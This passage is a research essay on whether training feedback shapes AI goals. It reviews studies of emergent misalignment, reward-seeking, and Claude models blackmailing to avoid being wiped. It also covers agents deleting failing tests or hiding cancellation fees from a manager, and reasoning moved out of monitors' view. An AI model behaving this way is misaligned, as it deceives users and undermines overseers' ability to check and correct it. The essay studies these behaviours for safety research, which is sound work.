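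The CoinRun experiments show that direct training can leave a system competent at the wrong thing, but they are weak evidence of how often this will happen in a language model. The CoinRun agents had learned nothing except the game, so they lacked the concepts that a language model learns in pretraining.

### Insecure code and bad medical advice

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, with a loss on every token of those answers. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o this way on 6,000 coding tasks. Each example answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention.

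The model learned to write insecure code, as it was trained to, but its behavior also changed in conversations unrelated to code. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was merely bored. On eight open-ended questions selected by the researchers, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

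In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. A model fine-tuned on this version showed almost no misalignment elsewhere. Both models had received token-by-token feedback on the same code, but the requests differed in what they implied about the sort of assistant that would write it.

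Later work reproduced the effect with other data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. In a follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, and had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced a general change in behaviour, which fitted the data better for a given amount of change to the weights. We would expect this from a bias towards simplicity, since "give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad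 advice, but only about medicine".

These experiments count against the idea that dense feedback keeps a model's behaviour close to the examples, but they don't show that dense feedback over a wide range of situations would fail too. The 6,000 answers were all code, so the model got no feedback on any other kind of conversation, and the researchers chose bad answers on purpose. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found that it took only a few hundred good examples to restore a model's behaviour (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025), though someone has to notice the problem first.

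Removing the bad examples before training doesn't always work. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from another model's answers by supervised fine-tuning alone. Unlike other models, it expressed negative emotion, got confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Filtering out answers that showed a trait worked surprisingly badly. For the date confusion and the blackmail, the researchers found small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with a different teacher model's removed the behaviour, but dropping the prompts altogether did not. They still don't know which features of the data carry the traits. Their update is informal, but it suggests that a dense signal can pass on traits that nobody reading the examples would spot.

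### Changing what a model believes about its grader

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, have made the most direct attempt to tell Helper from Scorer, the two policies of the hardware shop's assistant. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward hacking, by contrast, means earning a high reward through actions that the designers didn't intend. As an example of seeking reward without hacking it, *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that considers faking its test results and decides against it only because a grader would probably notice.

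Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. A second copy of the model reads documents in which the preferences are the other way round. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens of style guides, meeting transcripts and news articles, none of which describe how AI models behave. Both copies then write code for other tasks, and the researchers compare how often a feature *f*, such as double quotation marks, appears:

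Δ = logit *R*( grader likes *f*, users don't ) − logit *R*( users like *f*, grader doesn't )

*R* is the share of programs that contain the feature, and logit *R* is ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)). A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader.

The two parties' preferences must conflict. In early trials the researchers described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. If the grader liked double quotation marks, a model might then have written them to please users. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, because models recognized the test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

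To check the method, the team trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please one of three parties: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this happened because that version had learned its role least well, rather than because of a fault in the test.

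They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or (as a control) European law. When neither party was the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

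Quotation marks don't matter much, so the team ran a similar test of honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its work. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
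|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished barely changed its behavior. Learning that the grader wanted honesty had a very large effect. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

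Training that taught models to cheat strengthened their tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. After another group trained gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, its average shift in one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

Sparse feedback may have contributed to o3's reward-seeking, since the researchers think training on outcomes is the main cause. But a grader that marked every line of code would also have given a reward-seeking model more to aim at. The experiment doesn't vary how dense the feedback is, so we can't tell from it which effect would be larger.

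It has other limits. The documents describe a made-up world, and models recalled them poorly in some of the tasks. The o3 checkpoints are not the released product, and the tests mainly cover programming. The result may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way will become more reward-seeking, though one course project can't overturn the o3 result.

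Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of reward-seeking that don't depend on invented documents. When a user asked one o3 checkpoint for an odd number, it gave an even one after encountering information about a grader that rewarded even numbers. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that Anthropic's model was aware of a grader, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model hadn't written anything about it.

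### How rewards spread traits they don't mention

Price's equation, which describes how selection changes the average level of a trait, is one way to study how such tendencies spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using multiple-choice arithmetic. One question was (36 + 22) × 6, with a note that another person had suggested answer D. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the training run.

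To measure how much wrong suggestions influenced the model, the researchers asked it 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong suggestion, and checked whether its answers changed with the suggestion. A run contained 100 updates, each based on eight attempts at each of 16 questions, so the model received 12,800 marks, each carrying at most one bit of information. None of the marks referred to suggestions, but the influence of wrong suggestions still changed, and Price's equation closely predicted the changes. If suggestions are usually right, attempts that follow them tend to earn more reward, so training makes the model both follow suggestions and earn reward more often. The model was tiny by current standards and the task very simple, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems.

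How common a behaviour is to begin with also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviours spread using a formula that borrows from population genetics. In each batch of training, a behaviour's log-weight grows by

*k* · *π* · *A*

where *π* is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, *A* is how much better than average those attempts score, and *k* is a constant that depends on the training method. A behaviour that appears in half of all attempts therefore gains 50 times as much per batch as an equally successful one that appears in 1%. The report found that a model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning is a useful guide to its later behaviour, but that reinforcement learning can change it dramatically. Predictions improved when they also took account of how well each behaviour scored.

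Both ideas bear on whether more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

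To see why, suppose a training run has 100,000 updates. With ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 10,000 chances to grow stronger, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only about 100. A habit of working out what the grader wants can increase reward on every task, so it gets all 100,000 chances in both cases. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. On logarithmic scales, the variety needed for it to win is almost a straight line against its starting probability, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

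Variety helped in CoinRun because an agent that ran to the wall lost its reward when the coins were placed randomly. New kinds of task never put Scorer at a disadvantage, so the prediction doesn't contradict that result. A sincere wish to help would also get 100,000 chances in the example above, so the prediction is mainly a warning about training a model on many tasks with flawed graders, not a reason for developers to keep training narrow.

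### Advice that changed what a model did

Anthropic has published some of the best evidence that training can carry over to very different situations. Its Claude models had misbehaved in fictional tests designed to tempt them. In one, Claude handles a company's email and learns that an employee is about to wipe Claude and is having an affair. Models sometimes threatened to expose the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which training would stop such behavior in general, not only in the tests.

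They began with the obvious method, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant was tempted to misbehave but didn't. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant doesn't take the bait | 30 million | 15% |
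| Similar scenarios, assistant also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked least like the tests. In the advice conversations, the user had the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, while in the tests Claude had to act on its own. Yet training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of data that closely imitated the tests. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated assessment of its conduct.

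The content of the answers mattered most. When the researchers skipped the last stage of preparing the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how it should behave, the rate rose from 1% to 19%. The density of feedback can't explain why some data worked so much better, because all of this training was supervised fine-tuning with a loss on every token. The total amount of feedback can't explain it either, since the smallest set was among the most effective.

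Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about that written account, which Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers think a model with too little relevant safety training falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI systems act, much of it from science fiction. In smaller models, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning that targeted harmful behaviour.

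Variety also helped in the reinforcement learning. Most of Claude's earlier safety training consisted of ordinary conversations. The model improved faster on the tests of independent action when the team added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools, even though it never needed to use the tools. Variety should help when rewards track harmless behaviour, as these were meant to throughout.

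These results support critics of the evolution argument in a way that CoinRun does not, because training on one kind of case changed behaviour as intended in a very different kind. But the results only measure behaviour, and a model that had learned what Anthropic's graders look for might also decline to blackmail anyone. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in environments that encourage it. They also highlighted these techniques because the techniques generalized unusually well.

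A good score can be misleading when a model has trained directly on the test scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods. Lindsey (2026) describes this as a wider problem in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which discusses his team's work at Anthropic and appeared several months after *Teaching Claude Why*. He says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His assessment is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that well-chosen data can produce broad generalization, but it suggests that developers can't yet count on it.

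Sparse rewards can produce broad improvements too. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and a willingness to accept correction in realistic situations in areas such as health and education. The resulting model did better than one trained with the same amount of computing on over 80% of more than 50 separate benchmarks, and the gains persisted when testers pressured it to misbehave.

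Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, and their own data. They trained it for 100 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 attempts per prompt, or 51,200 attempts in total. The model improved on new subjects and on general tests of alignment, and it became better at resisting instructions to play a harmful character. Other models improved much less. The researchers suspect that their data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

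AI agents can now do some of the work of finding such methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents could try one method after another because a public benchmark already existed for each problem.

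### An experiment that would isolate density

None of these experiments changes only the density of feedback. Supervised fine-tuning usually differs from reinforcement learning in who wrote the training text, what the signal measures and how often the model gets it. Similarly, rewarding each step of a solution rather than only the final answer makes feedback more frequent, but it also changes what the feedback measures.

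The arithmetic questions with suggestions could separate these effects. Suppose that every suggestion in training is right, so that a model can earn full marks for the answer either by calculating or by copying. Three copies of the same model then train on the same questions:

| Version | What the marker checks | When the model gets its marks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The answer | At the end |
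| One total | Each step and the answer | At the end, as a single sum |
| Step by step | Each step and the answer | After each step |

For (36 + 22) × 6, a model might write that 36 + 22 is 56 and then choose 348 because someone suggested it. This would get full marks in the "answer only" version but lose a mark for the addition in the other two. Any difference between "answer only" and "one total" would come from what the marker checks, and any difference between "one total" and "step by step" would come from the density of the feedback. In the test, the researchers would give each model wrong suggestions and count how often it followed them.

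The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives a prediction. Let *m*ₜ be the mark for step *t* and *M* the sum of all the marks. The average update for "one total" is proportional to

E[ Σ *M* · ∇ log *p*( step *t* ) ]

and for "step by step" it is proportional to

E[ Σ ( *m*ₜ + *m*ₜ₊₁ + … ) · ∇ log *p*( step *t* ) ]

The second expression leaves out the marks from before step *t*. A step can't affect earlier marks, so their contribution averages to zero and the two expressions are equal. For a model with given weights, denser marks therefore push in the same direction on average, but with less noise. If "one total" led to more copying, the noise would be the cause, perhaps because a model trained on a noisy signal settles on whichever habit is rewarded soonest.

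A fair comparison would have to match the models' success on the training questions, because the one with denser marks would probably learn faster. It would also need many runs, since results can vary a lot between runs. The same design could test honesty, which is more important than arithmetic. Researchers could mark an assistant's honesty at each step of a task or once at the end, then use the invented documents of Højmark and colleagues to see which version depends more on what its grader rewards.

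In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues trained a model with 11 billion weights on a card game that involves combining four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The model began with 11.5% accuracy under the new rule. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised this to 15.0%, while further supervised training on example solutions lowered it to 3.4%. The denser supervised signal did worse, but the two methods differed in more than density, because the supervised model copied someone else's text while the reinforcement-trained model learned from its own attempts. The experiment also measured a skill rather than a goal, and a model can fail to apply a new rule without having the wrong goal.

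Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o through supervised fine-tuning on bad answers, and in another OpenAI model, o3-mini, through reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. So the effect doesn't require a loss on every token. But because they used a different model for each method, comparing the size of the effects can't show how much the density of feedback contributes.

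Kutasov and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison. They used the same sets of prompts for supervised fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, and report "similar effects". If that holds up, it suggests that the density of feedback made little difference to how widely the training generalized. However, they give no figures for this comparison. The methods also differed in more than density, because supervised fine-tuning used prepared answers while reinforcement learning scored the model's own. The effects of these two differences could have offset each other.

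## Where two-level learning returns in AI

In those experiments, gradient descent set the weights, which then stayed fixed while researchers tested the model. Many AI systems keep learning after training. A chatbot picks up facts from the current conversation, an agent can keep notes from one week to the next, and some experimental models change their weights as they read. In these cases, training produces a learner that later experience develops further, an arrangement the level objection treats as special to evolution.

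Pope listed what an AI developer would have to do to reproduce the human case. His main target was the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a predicted jump in AI ability that alignment doesn't survive, but he blames the same arrangement for the gap between human values and fitness. The developer would have to:

1. create an inner optimizer whose own objective makes no mention of what the developer wants;
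2. give it roughly billions of times as much optimization power as the outer process has;
3. let it run without supervision, limits or corrections from the outer process.

Pope compares this to a carmaker fitting landmines instead of hubcaps. He suggests that developers who fear they have done it by accident look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the outer optimizer does.

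Four arrangements in AI have some resemblance to the human one:

| | Outer process | Inner process | What the inner process changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Natural selection | Learning during a life | Connections in the brain |
| Long reasoning | Training | Working through one problem | Activations and the text so far |
| Agents that remember | Training | Learning on the job | Notes, or the weights themselves |
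| Meta-learning | A search for a good learner | Learning one task | Usually weights |
| The AI industry | Developers choosing code, data and rewards | Training one model | Weights |

### Learning from the text at hand

A language model can learn something new without any change to its weights. Suppose a bakery owner pastes in six invoices, each filed under a code she invented, and asks the model to file a seventh. The model can often work out her system. Researchers call this ability in-context learning, and pretraining produced it without anyone programming it. What the model learns this way exists only in its activations and in the text, so it disappears when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person can't form new memories.

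Long chains of reasoning take in-context learning further. A model may write thousands of tokens about a hard problem, try a method that fails, then try another, with each token becoming input for the next. In the comments on Pope's essay, one reader asked whether this largely meets his three conditions. Another pointed out two differences from evolution. Training can update the model on the reasoning itself, whereas selection couldn't write what an organism perceived into its offspring's DNA. The model also keeps its concepts of what people value from one problem to the next, while every newborn has to learn them from scratch.

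Access to the reasoning helps only if someone uses it well. Suppose a model repairing a program writes that it will delete the failing test. A monitor can find that sentence, and training could make it less likely. But if training rewards only the outcome and deleting the test works, the update makes the sentence more likely. Penalizing the sentence is also risky, because the model might keep deleting tests and stop writing about it. The reader who pointed out the differences thinks training on the reasoning is a bad idea whatever evolution shows, and expects developers to move reasoning out of human language, which isn't the best medium for every problem. Monitors would then have much less to read.

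Reasoning involves far fewer inner steps per outer step than Pope's figure of 1.26 billion updates in a human generation. If each token counts as a step, an answer of 10,000 tokens contains 10,000 inner steps before the outer process can act. A million-token software task contains a million, still over 1,000 times fewer than Pope's figure. The outer process also does more of the arithmetic than the inner one. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per weight to write a token, and training on that token takes about six. Natural selection did no comparable processing of the details of a life. But these ratios apply only during training. Once a model is in use, it may write for millions of people while the outer process does nothing.

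Another commenter thought Pope's conditions were stricter than necessary. The commenter argued that in-context learning is much faster than gradient descent, so an inner learner could gather a lot of knowledge before any correction arrived. It could also make the corrections ineffective, for example by avoiding the behaviour that training would reward. The commenter expected similar failures even if selection had acted directly on behaviour, with no reward circuitry in between.

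Pope replied that his "inner optimizer" was the brain's rule for adjusting its connections, not the intelligence that the rule eventually produces. He also doubted the difference in speed, estimating that in-context learning and gradient descent are within about a factor of ten of each other overall. Prompting works best on things close to what the model already knows. A model trained only on text can classify images from a few examples in a prompt, but only badly, whereas direct training can make it do this well. Pope regards selection acting directly on behaviour as a crude approximation to gradient descent, with most of the same tendencies.

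For value drift, what the inner learner is learning to do matters more than how fast it learns. In-context learning has no separate reward signal like the one from a child's reward circuitry. How a model uses the bakery's invoices depends on dispositions that training has already put into its weights. If it uses them to deceive the owner, the likely source is a problem common to all directly trained networks, in which rival motives earn the same score, rather than a second set of rewards.

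Researchers also disagree about whether gradient descent readily builds optimizers inside a network. An unfinished draft, *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, argues that algorithms that optimize by looping should be hard for gradient descent to discover. Its author nearly abandoned the argument after finding a paper in which a variant of gradient descent appeared inside simplified one-layer transformers, but decided that the training problems were too special to refute it. Written reasoning makes this disagreement less important in practice. Each pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, but the model can run more passes by writing more tokens, so it doesn't need a hidden loop to search.

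### Notes, and weights that change in use

An agent with a memory file can carry what it learns from one job to the next. A coding agent, for example, might leave itself a note about where to look when a certain kind of bug comes back. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory together can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

Other lessons can do harm. An agent that books travel for an office might notice that the manager approves trips faster when the summary doesn't mention cancellation fees, and write "keep summaries short, leave out fees" in its file. Every later booking would then follow the note, even though no developer rewarded this and the weights haven't changed. The inner process would have picked up a bad habit after the outer one stopped, much as a person might. The agent's habit is much easier to fix than a person's, though, because anyone who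 opens the file can delete the line.

How reassuring this is depends on how much an agent can learn through notes. According to *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a language model's real understanding has to be in its weights. In a trivial sense, a model with a long enough context could do anything by following the steps of a computer program without understanding them, but this is unrealistic, according to the essay. If the essay is right, agents that master new fields on the job will need weights that change, and their files won't reveal most of what they have learned.

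Updating a model's weights while it is in use is hard to do well. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that it usually leads to "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning overwrites old, or allows only very small updates because a day's work contains so little useful data. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) offers a way around this by splitting learning between the weights, which change slowly, and an optimized piece of context, which changes fast. On reasoning tasks, this combination needed up to three times fewer samples than reinforcement learning on the weights alone. The trained models also stayed closer to the original (up to 70% less KL divergence) and forgot less. So at least some task-specific learning can go into text with no loss of performance, which supports the case for notes. However, both kinds of learning in this method happen during training, where developers control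 them.

NVIDIA describes a more thoroughly two-level method, test-time training, in which a model keeps training on whatever it is reading. *Learning Long Context at Inference* gives the details. The researchers pretrained a model on 164 billion tokens in sequences of 8,000, then fine-tuned it on sequences of up to 128,000. An inner loop goes through each sequence in chunks of 1,000 tokens and updates weights after each chunk:

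*W*ₖ = *W*ₖ₋₁ − *η* · ∇*L*ₖ( *W*ₖ₋₁ )

where *L*ₖ is the prediction error on chunk *k*. The outer loop looks for starting weights *W*₀ from which this learning goes well, so that the total

*L*₁( *W*₀ ) + *L*₂( *W*₁ ) + *L*₃( *W*₂ ) + …

is as small as possible. The starting weights correspond to a genome, and the text corresponds to the experiences of a life.

This has the structure of the human case but lacks most of what made that structure troublesome. Both loops optimize next-token prediction. The outer loop can calculate how a change in the starting weights will affect the finished learner, a factor natural selection could not calculate. It can also make a correction after only eight chunks of an ordinary training sequence, or 128 chunks of the longest. Having two levels of optimization is therefore not enough by itself to produce value drift.

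Supervision is different, because the inner loop continues after the outer one has finished. Suppose an agent kept its weight changes permanently and read ten million tokens between weekly checks. At one update per 1,000 tokens, it would make 10,000 unsupervised updates a week. That is far fewer than Pope's billion, but an inner process doesn't need anywhere near a billion steps to change how a model behaves. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour in unrelated conversations by training it on only 6,000 examples of insecure code.

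Safety tests of such an agent would also go out of date as it learned. Stephanie Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) that many current techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that doesn't change. If a company tests its agent on Monday and the agent learns from customers all week, by Friday customers are using a version that nobody has tested.

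In his 2025 review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes makes a related distinction between tools that developers use before release and supervision while the system runs. He supports testing before release but doesn't think it can give much confidence about an AI that keeps learning for years. He notes that he has seen a lot of human behaviour and still has little idea what humanity will be like in the future. Supervision during use seems more important to him, since his imaginary designer Ev never checked on her humans.

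Byrnes distinguishes this kind of learning from AI systems designing better AI systems, which readers of his review tended to confuse with it. Humans have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. An AI that improved in this way would become more capable without any change to its original training code. Its developers might have nothing to approve or reject, because there would be no new model.

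Developers choose how long an AI runs between corrections. Pope points out that they can set any ratio of supervision to operation and step in when they want to. A commenter on Byrnes's earlier essay expected a cycle in which developers release a system for days or longer, then train it again. Checking costs money and interrupts work, so some companies will probably choose long intervals. Unlike natural selection, though, those companies could shorten the intervals later.

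### Can a search build the learner?

The outer loop in NVIDIA's method is an example of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. An older example, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), looks for starting weights *θ* from which a network can master a new task in a few steps of gradient descent, such as recognizing the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet. For each practice task *i*, the inner loop takes a step

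*θ*ᵢ = *θ* − *α* · ∇*L*ᵢ( *θ* )

and the outer loop adjusts *θ* to reduce the sum of the errors *L*ᵢ( *θ*ᵢ ) that remain.

Pope uses MAML as evidence that developers have no reason to copy evolution's extreme ratio of inner-loop to outer-loop computing. In the original method, that ratio was between 10 and 40. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop's computing, and even after removing the whole loop, because the starting weights already contained most of the useful features. Pope reasons that if a ratio of 40 was wasteful, developers would never use a ratio of a billion.

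The result is convincing for tasks that resemble the practice tasks, but it is weaker evidence about a system that has to absorb things nobody could have prepared it for, such as the plot of a new novel or the habits of a particular office. NVIDIA's method uses its inner loop to absorb this kind of information, and NVIDIA found the loop highly effective once meta-learning had prepared the starting weights. So developers sometimes have a good reason to build a second level, although the ratios are still nowhere near evolution's.

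An algorithm can also search for the learning rule itself. Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that such a search is unlikely to produce a powerful learner from scratch. The analogy he rejects has three parts: an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the outer one. Human evolution fits all three, but Byrnes expects advanced AI to fit at most two.

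One of Byrnes's reasons is the shortage of feedback. If the inner learner starts with no knowledge, each trial has to last until the learner understands the world, which he guesses would take weeks or months at least. A project that had time for 50 trials would learn only dozens of bits, enough to tune a few settings but not to design an unfamiliar algorithm. By contrast, the process that trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, used many gigabytes of information. Byrnes can't imagine programmers waiting decades for a blind search when they could look at each result and improve the design themselves.

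A search could save time by giving the inner learner a lot of knowledge at the start, as pretraining does. Byrnes sees a different obstacle, which is that developers would need one algorithm that builds understanding in the weights during training and another, which they didn't design, that builds it in the activations afterwards. In his view, they would have to solve the hardest problem in AI twice. Training might not encourage the second algorithm. A model can answer quiz questions about a biology textbook either by learning from the book or by already knowing the biology, and the more it knows at the start, the less it gains from being able to learn.

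He also expects a learner found by search to run slowly. A network that mostly multiplies matrices can imitate a program for sorting a list, but an ordinary sorting program would be far faster. Byrnes had in mind a slowdown of several orders of magnitude. One commenter replied that it would be well under a factor of ten for nearly any algorithm people care about if developers chose a network design that suits their hardware.

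Commenters offered Byrnes two more examples. The first was GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, which could read an article and then answer questions about it. That looked to them like a learning algorithm that gradient descent had found. One suspected that Byrnes was in effect defining a learning algorithm as one that people understand, which would make it unsurprising that people had designed them all. Byrnes answered that GPT-3 was combining ideas it had already learned, much as a person who sees a hat made of bananas for the first time understands it at once. He said learning linear algebra is different because each new concept builds on earlier ones, and he thought this required changes to the weights. The commenter saw no reason why an external memory or a very large internal state couldn't work instead.

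Byrnes had called this the weakest part of his case, and it has held up the least well. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at a time, while the longest sequences in NVIDIA's experiment were over 60 times that length. Models that reason at length, try things out and consult their own notes have much of what he thought would be hard to produce by search. Gradient descent has built a capable inner learner, though it uses the same weights that store the rest of the model's knowledge.

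The other example was a 2021 experiment in which Co-Reyes and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find new rules for reinforcement learning. One search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method that people had invented decades earlier. Byrnes was unimpressed because, by his count, the search had supplied at most 104 bits, in the form of one formula, and running it would require thousands of lines of code written by people. The researchers had also made sure that the known method was among the options. They could explain why the winning formula made sense, so the people running the outer process could still inspect what it had produced.

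None of this settles whether an AI's goals will go wrong. A commenter pointed out that evolution may be a poor guide to how people will build advanced AI but still a good guide to how a trained system can end up with the wrong goals. Byrnes agreed that his essay was about how AI will be built, and said it was no reason for complacency about safety. He worries about the relationship between the brain's built-in rewards and the learning system they train, which he considers a different problem from evolution's but not an easier one.

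### Developers in the place of evolution

Several commenters have proposed that if training code corresponds to the genome, the AI industry corresponds to natural selection. One suggested adding a row to Byrnes's comparison in which code evolves over thousands of days, as better software succeeds in the market, gains academic prestige and wins over researchers. On this mapping, training is the inner process, although gradient descent acts directly on the weights.

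Much of Pope's description of evolution then fits AI as well. Developers influence a model's values only indirectly, by choosing the training code, data and rewards. Many new models start from random weights, so the learning in their predecessors' weights is lost. Nearly all the computing happens inside the training runs. *A lens on the sharp left turn*, an essay from September 2025, restates Pope's view that AI training resembles a single continuous lifetime. That describes one model well, but a company's successive models are closer to generations. They also have something like a culture, since each learns from much the same body of human writing, and older models help grade or write the training data for newer ones.

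Byrnes argued that the world as a whole might meet Pope's conditions even if no single developer would. He said that some influential people don't take the risks seriously, and that one group's training run could produce a model much more capable than any before it. Pope replied that he didn't expect any developer to suddenly have 100,000 to a billion times as much computing power as its predecessors. He added that the industry selects roughly for success on benchmarks and in attracting funding, so it would be good news if a model *failed* to adopt that as its goal.

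Byrnes called the computing threshold a straw man, because better algorithms could produce a large jump without it. Pope's other answer is stronger, and the farm foxes support it. But it covers only what the market rewards, not what developers intend.

AI developers read what a model writes, stop a run that is going badly and apply gradient descent again to correct a fault. They also choose most of the experiences the model learns from, whereas selection acted in whatever environment there was. If developers only accepted or rejected finished models, the industry would learn extremely slowly. A company that trained four major models a year and learned only whether each had turned out well would get at most four bits a year. By comparison, Belyaev's team got up to about 23,000 bits from 40 years of breeding foxes.

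Small experiments provide much of the missing feedback. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, partly because extensive tuning at full size wasn't feasible. Motives are harder to predict this way, because experiments on a model too weak to work out how its grader operates can't show what a stronger model will do after working it out.

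Pope's account of sugar and fitness also describes how a company could easily go wrong, by continuing to use a reward function *F* in new conditions after it has stopped tracking what the company wants. Suppose *F* is a reward model fitted to people's ratings of short chat answers, where the clearest answer was usually also the most accurate. The company then uses *F* to train agents that spend a week on an engineering report. A report can be clear but rest on a miscalculated load, and *F* would still reward it. Unlike natural selection, the company could have an engineer check the calculations and refit *F* before the next run.
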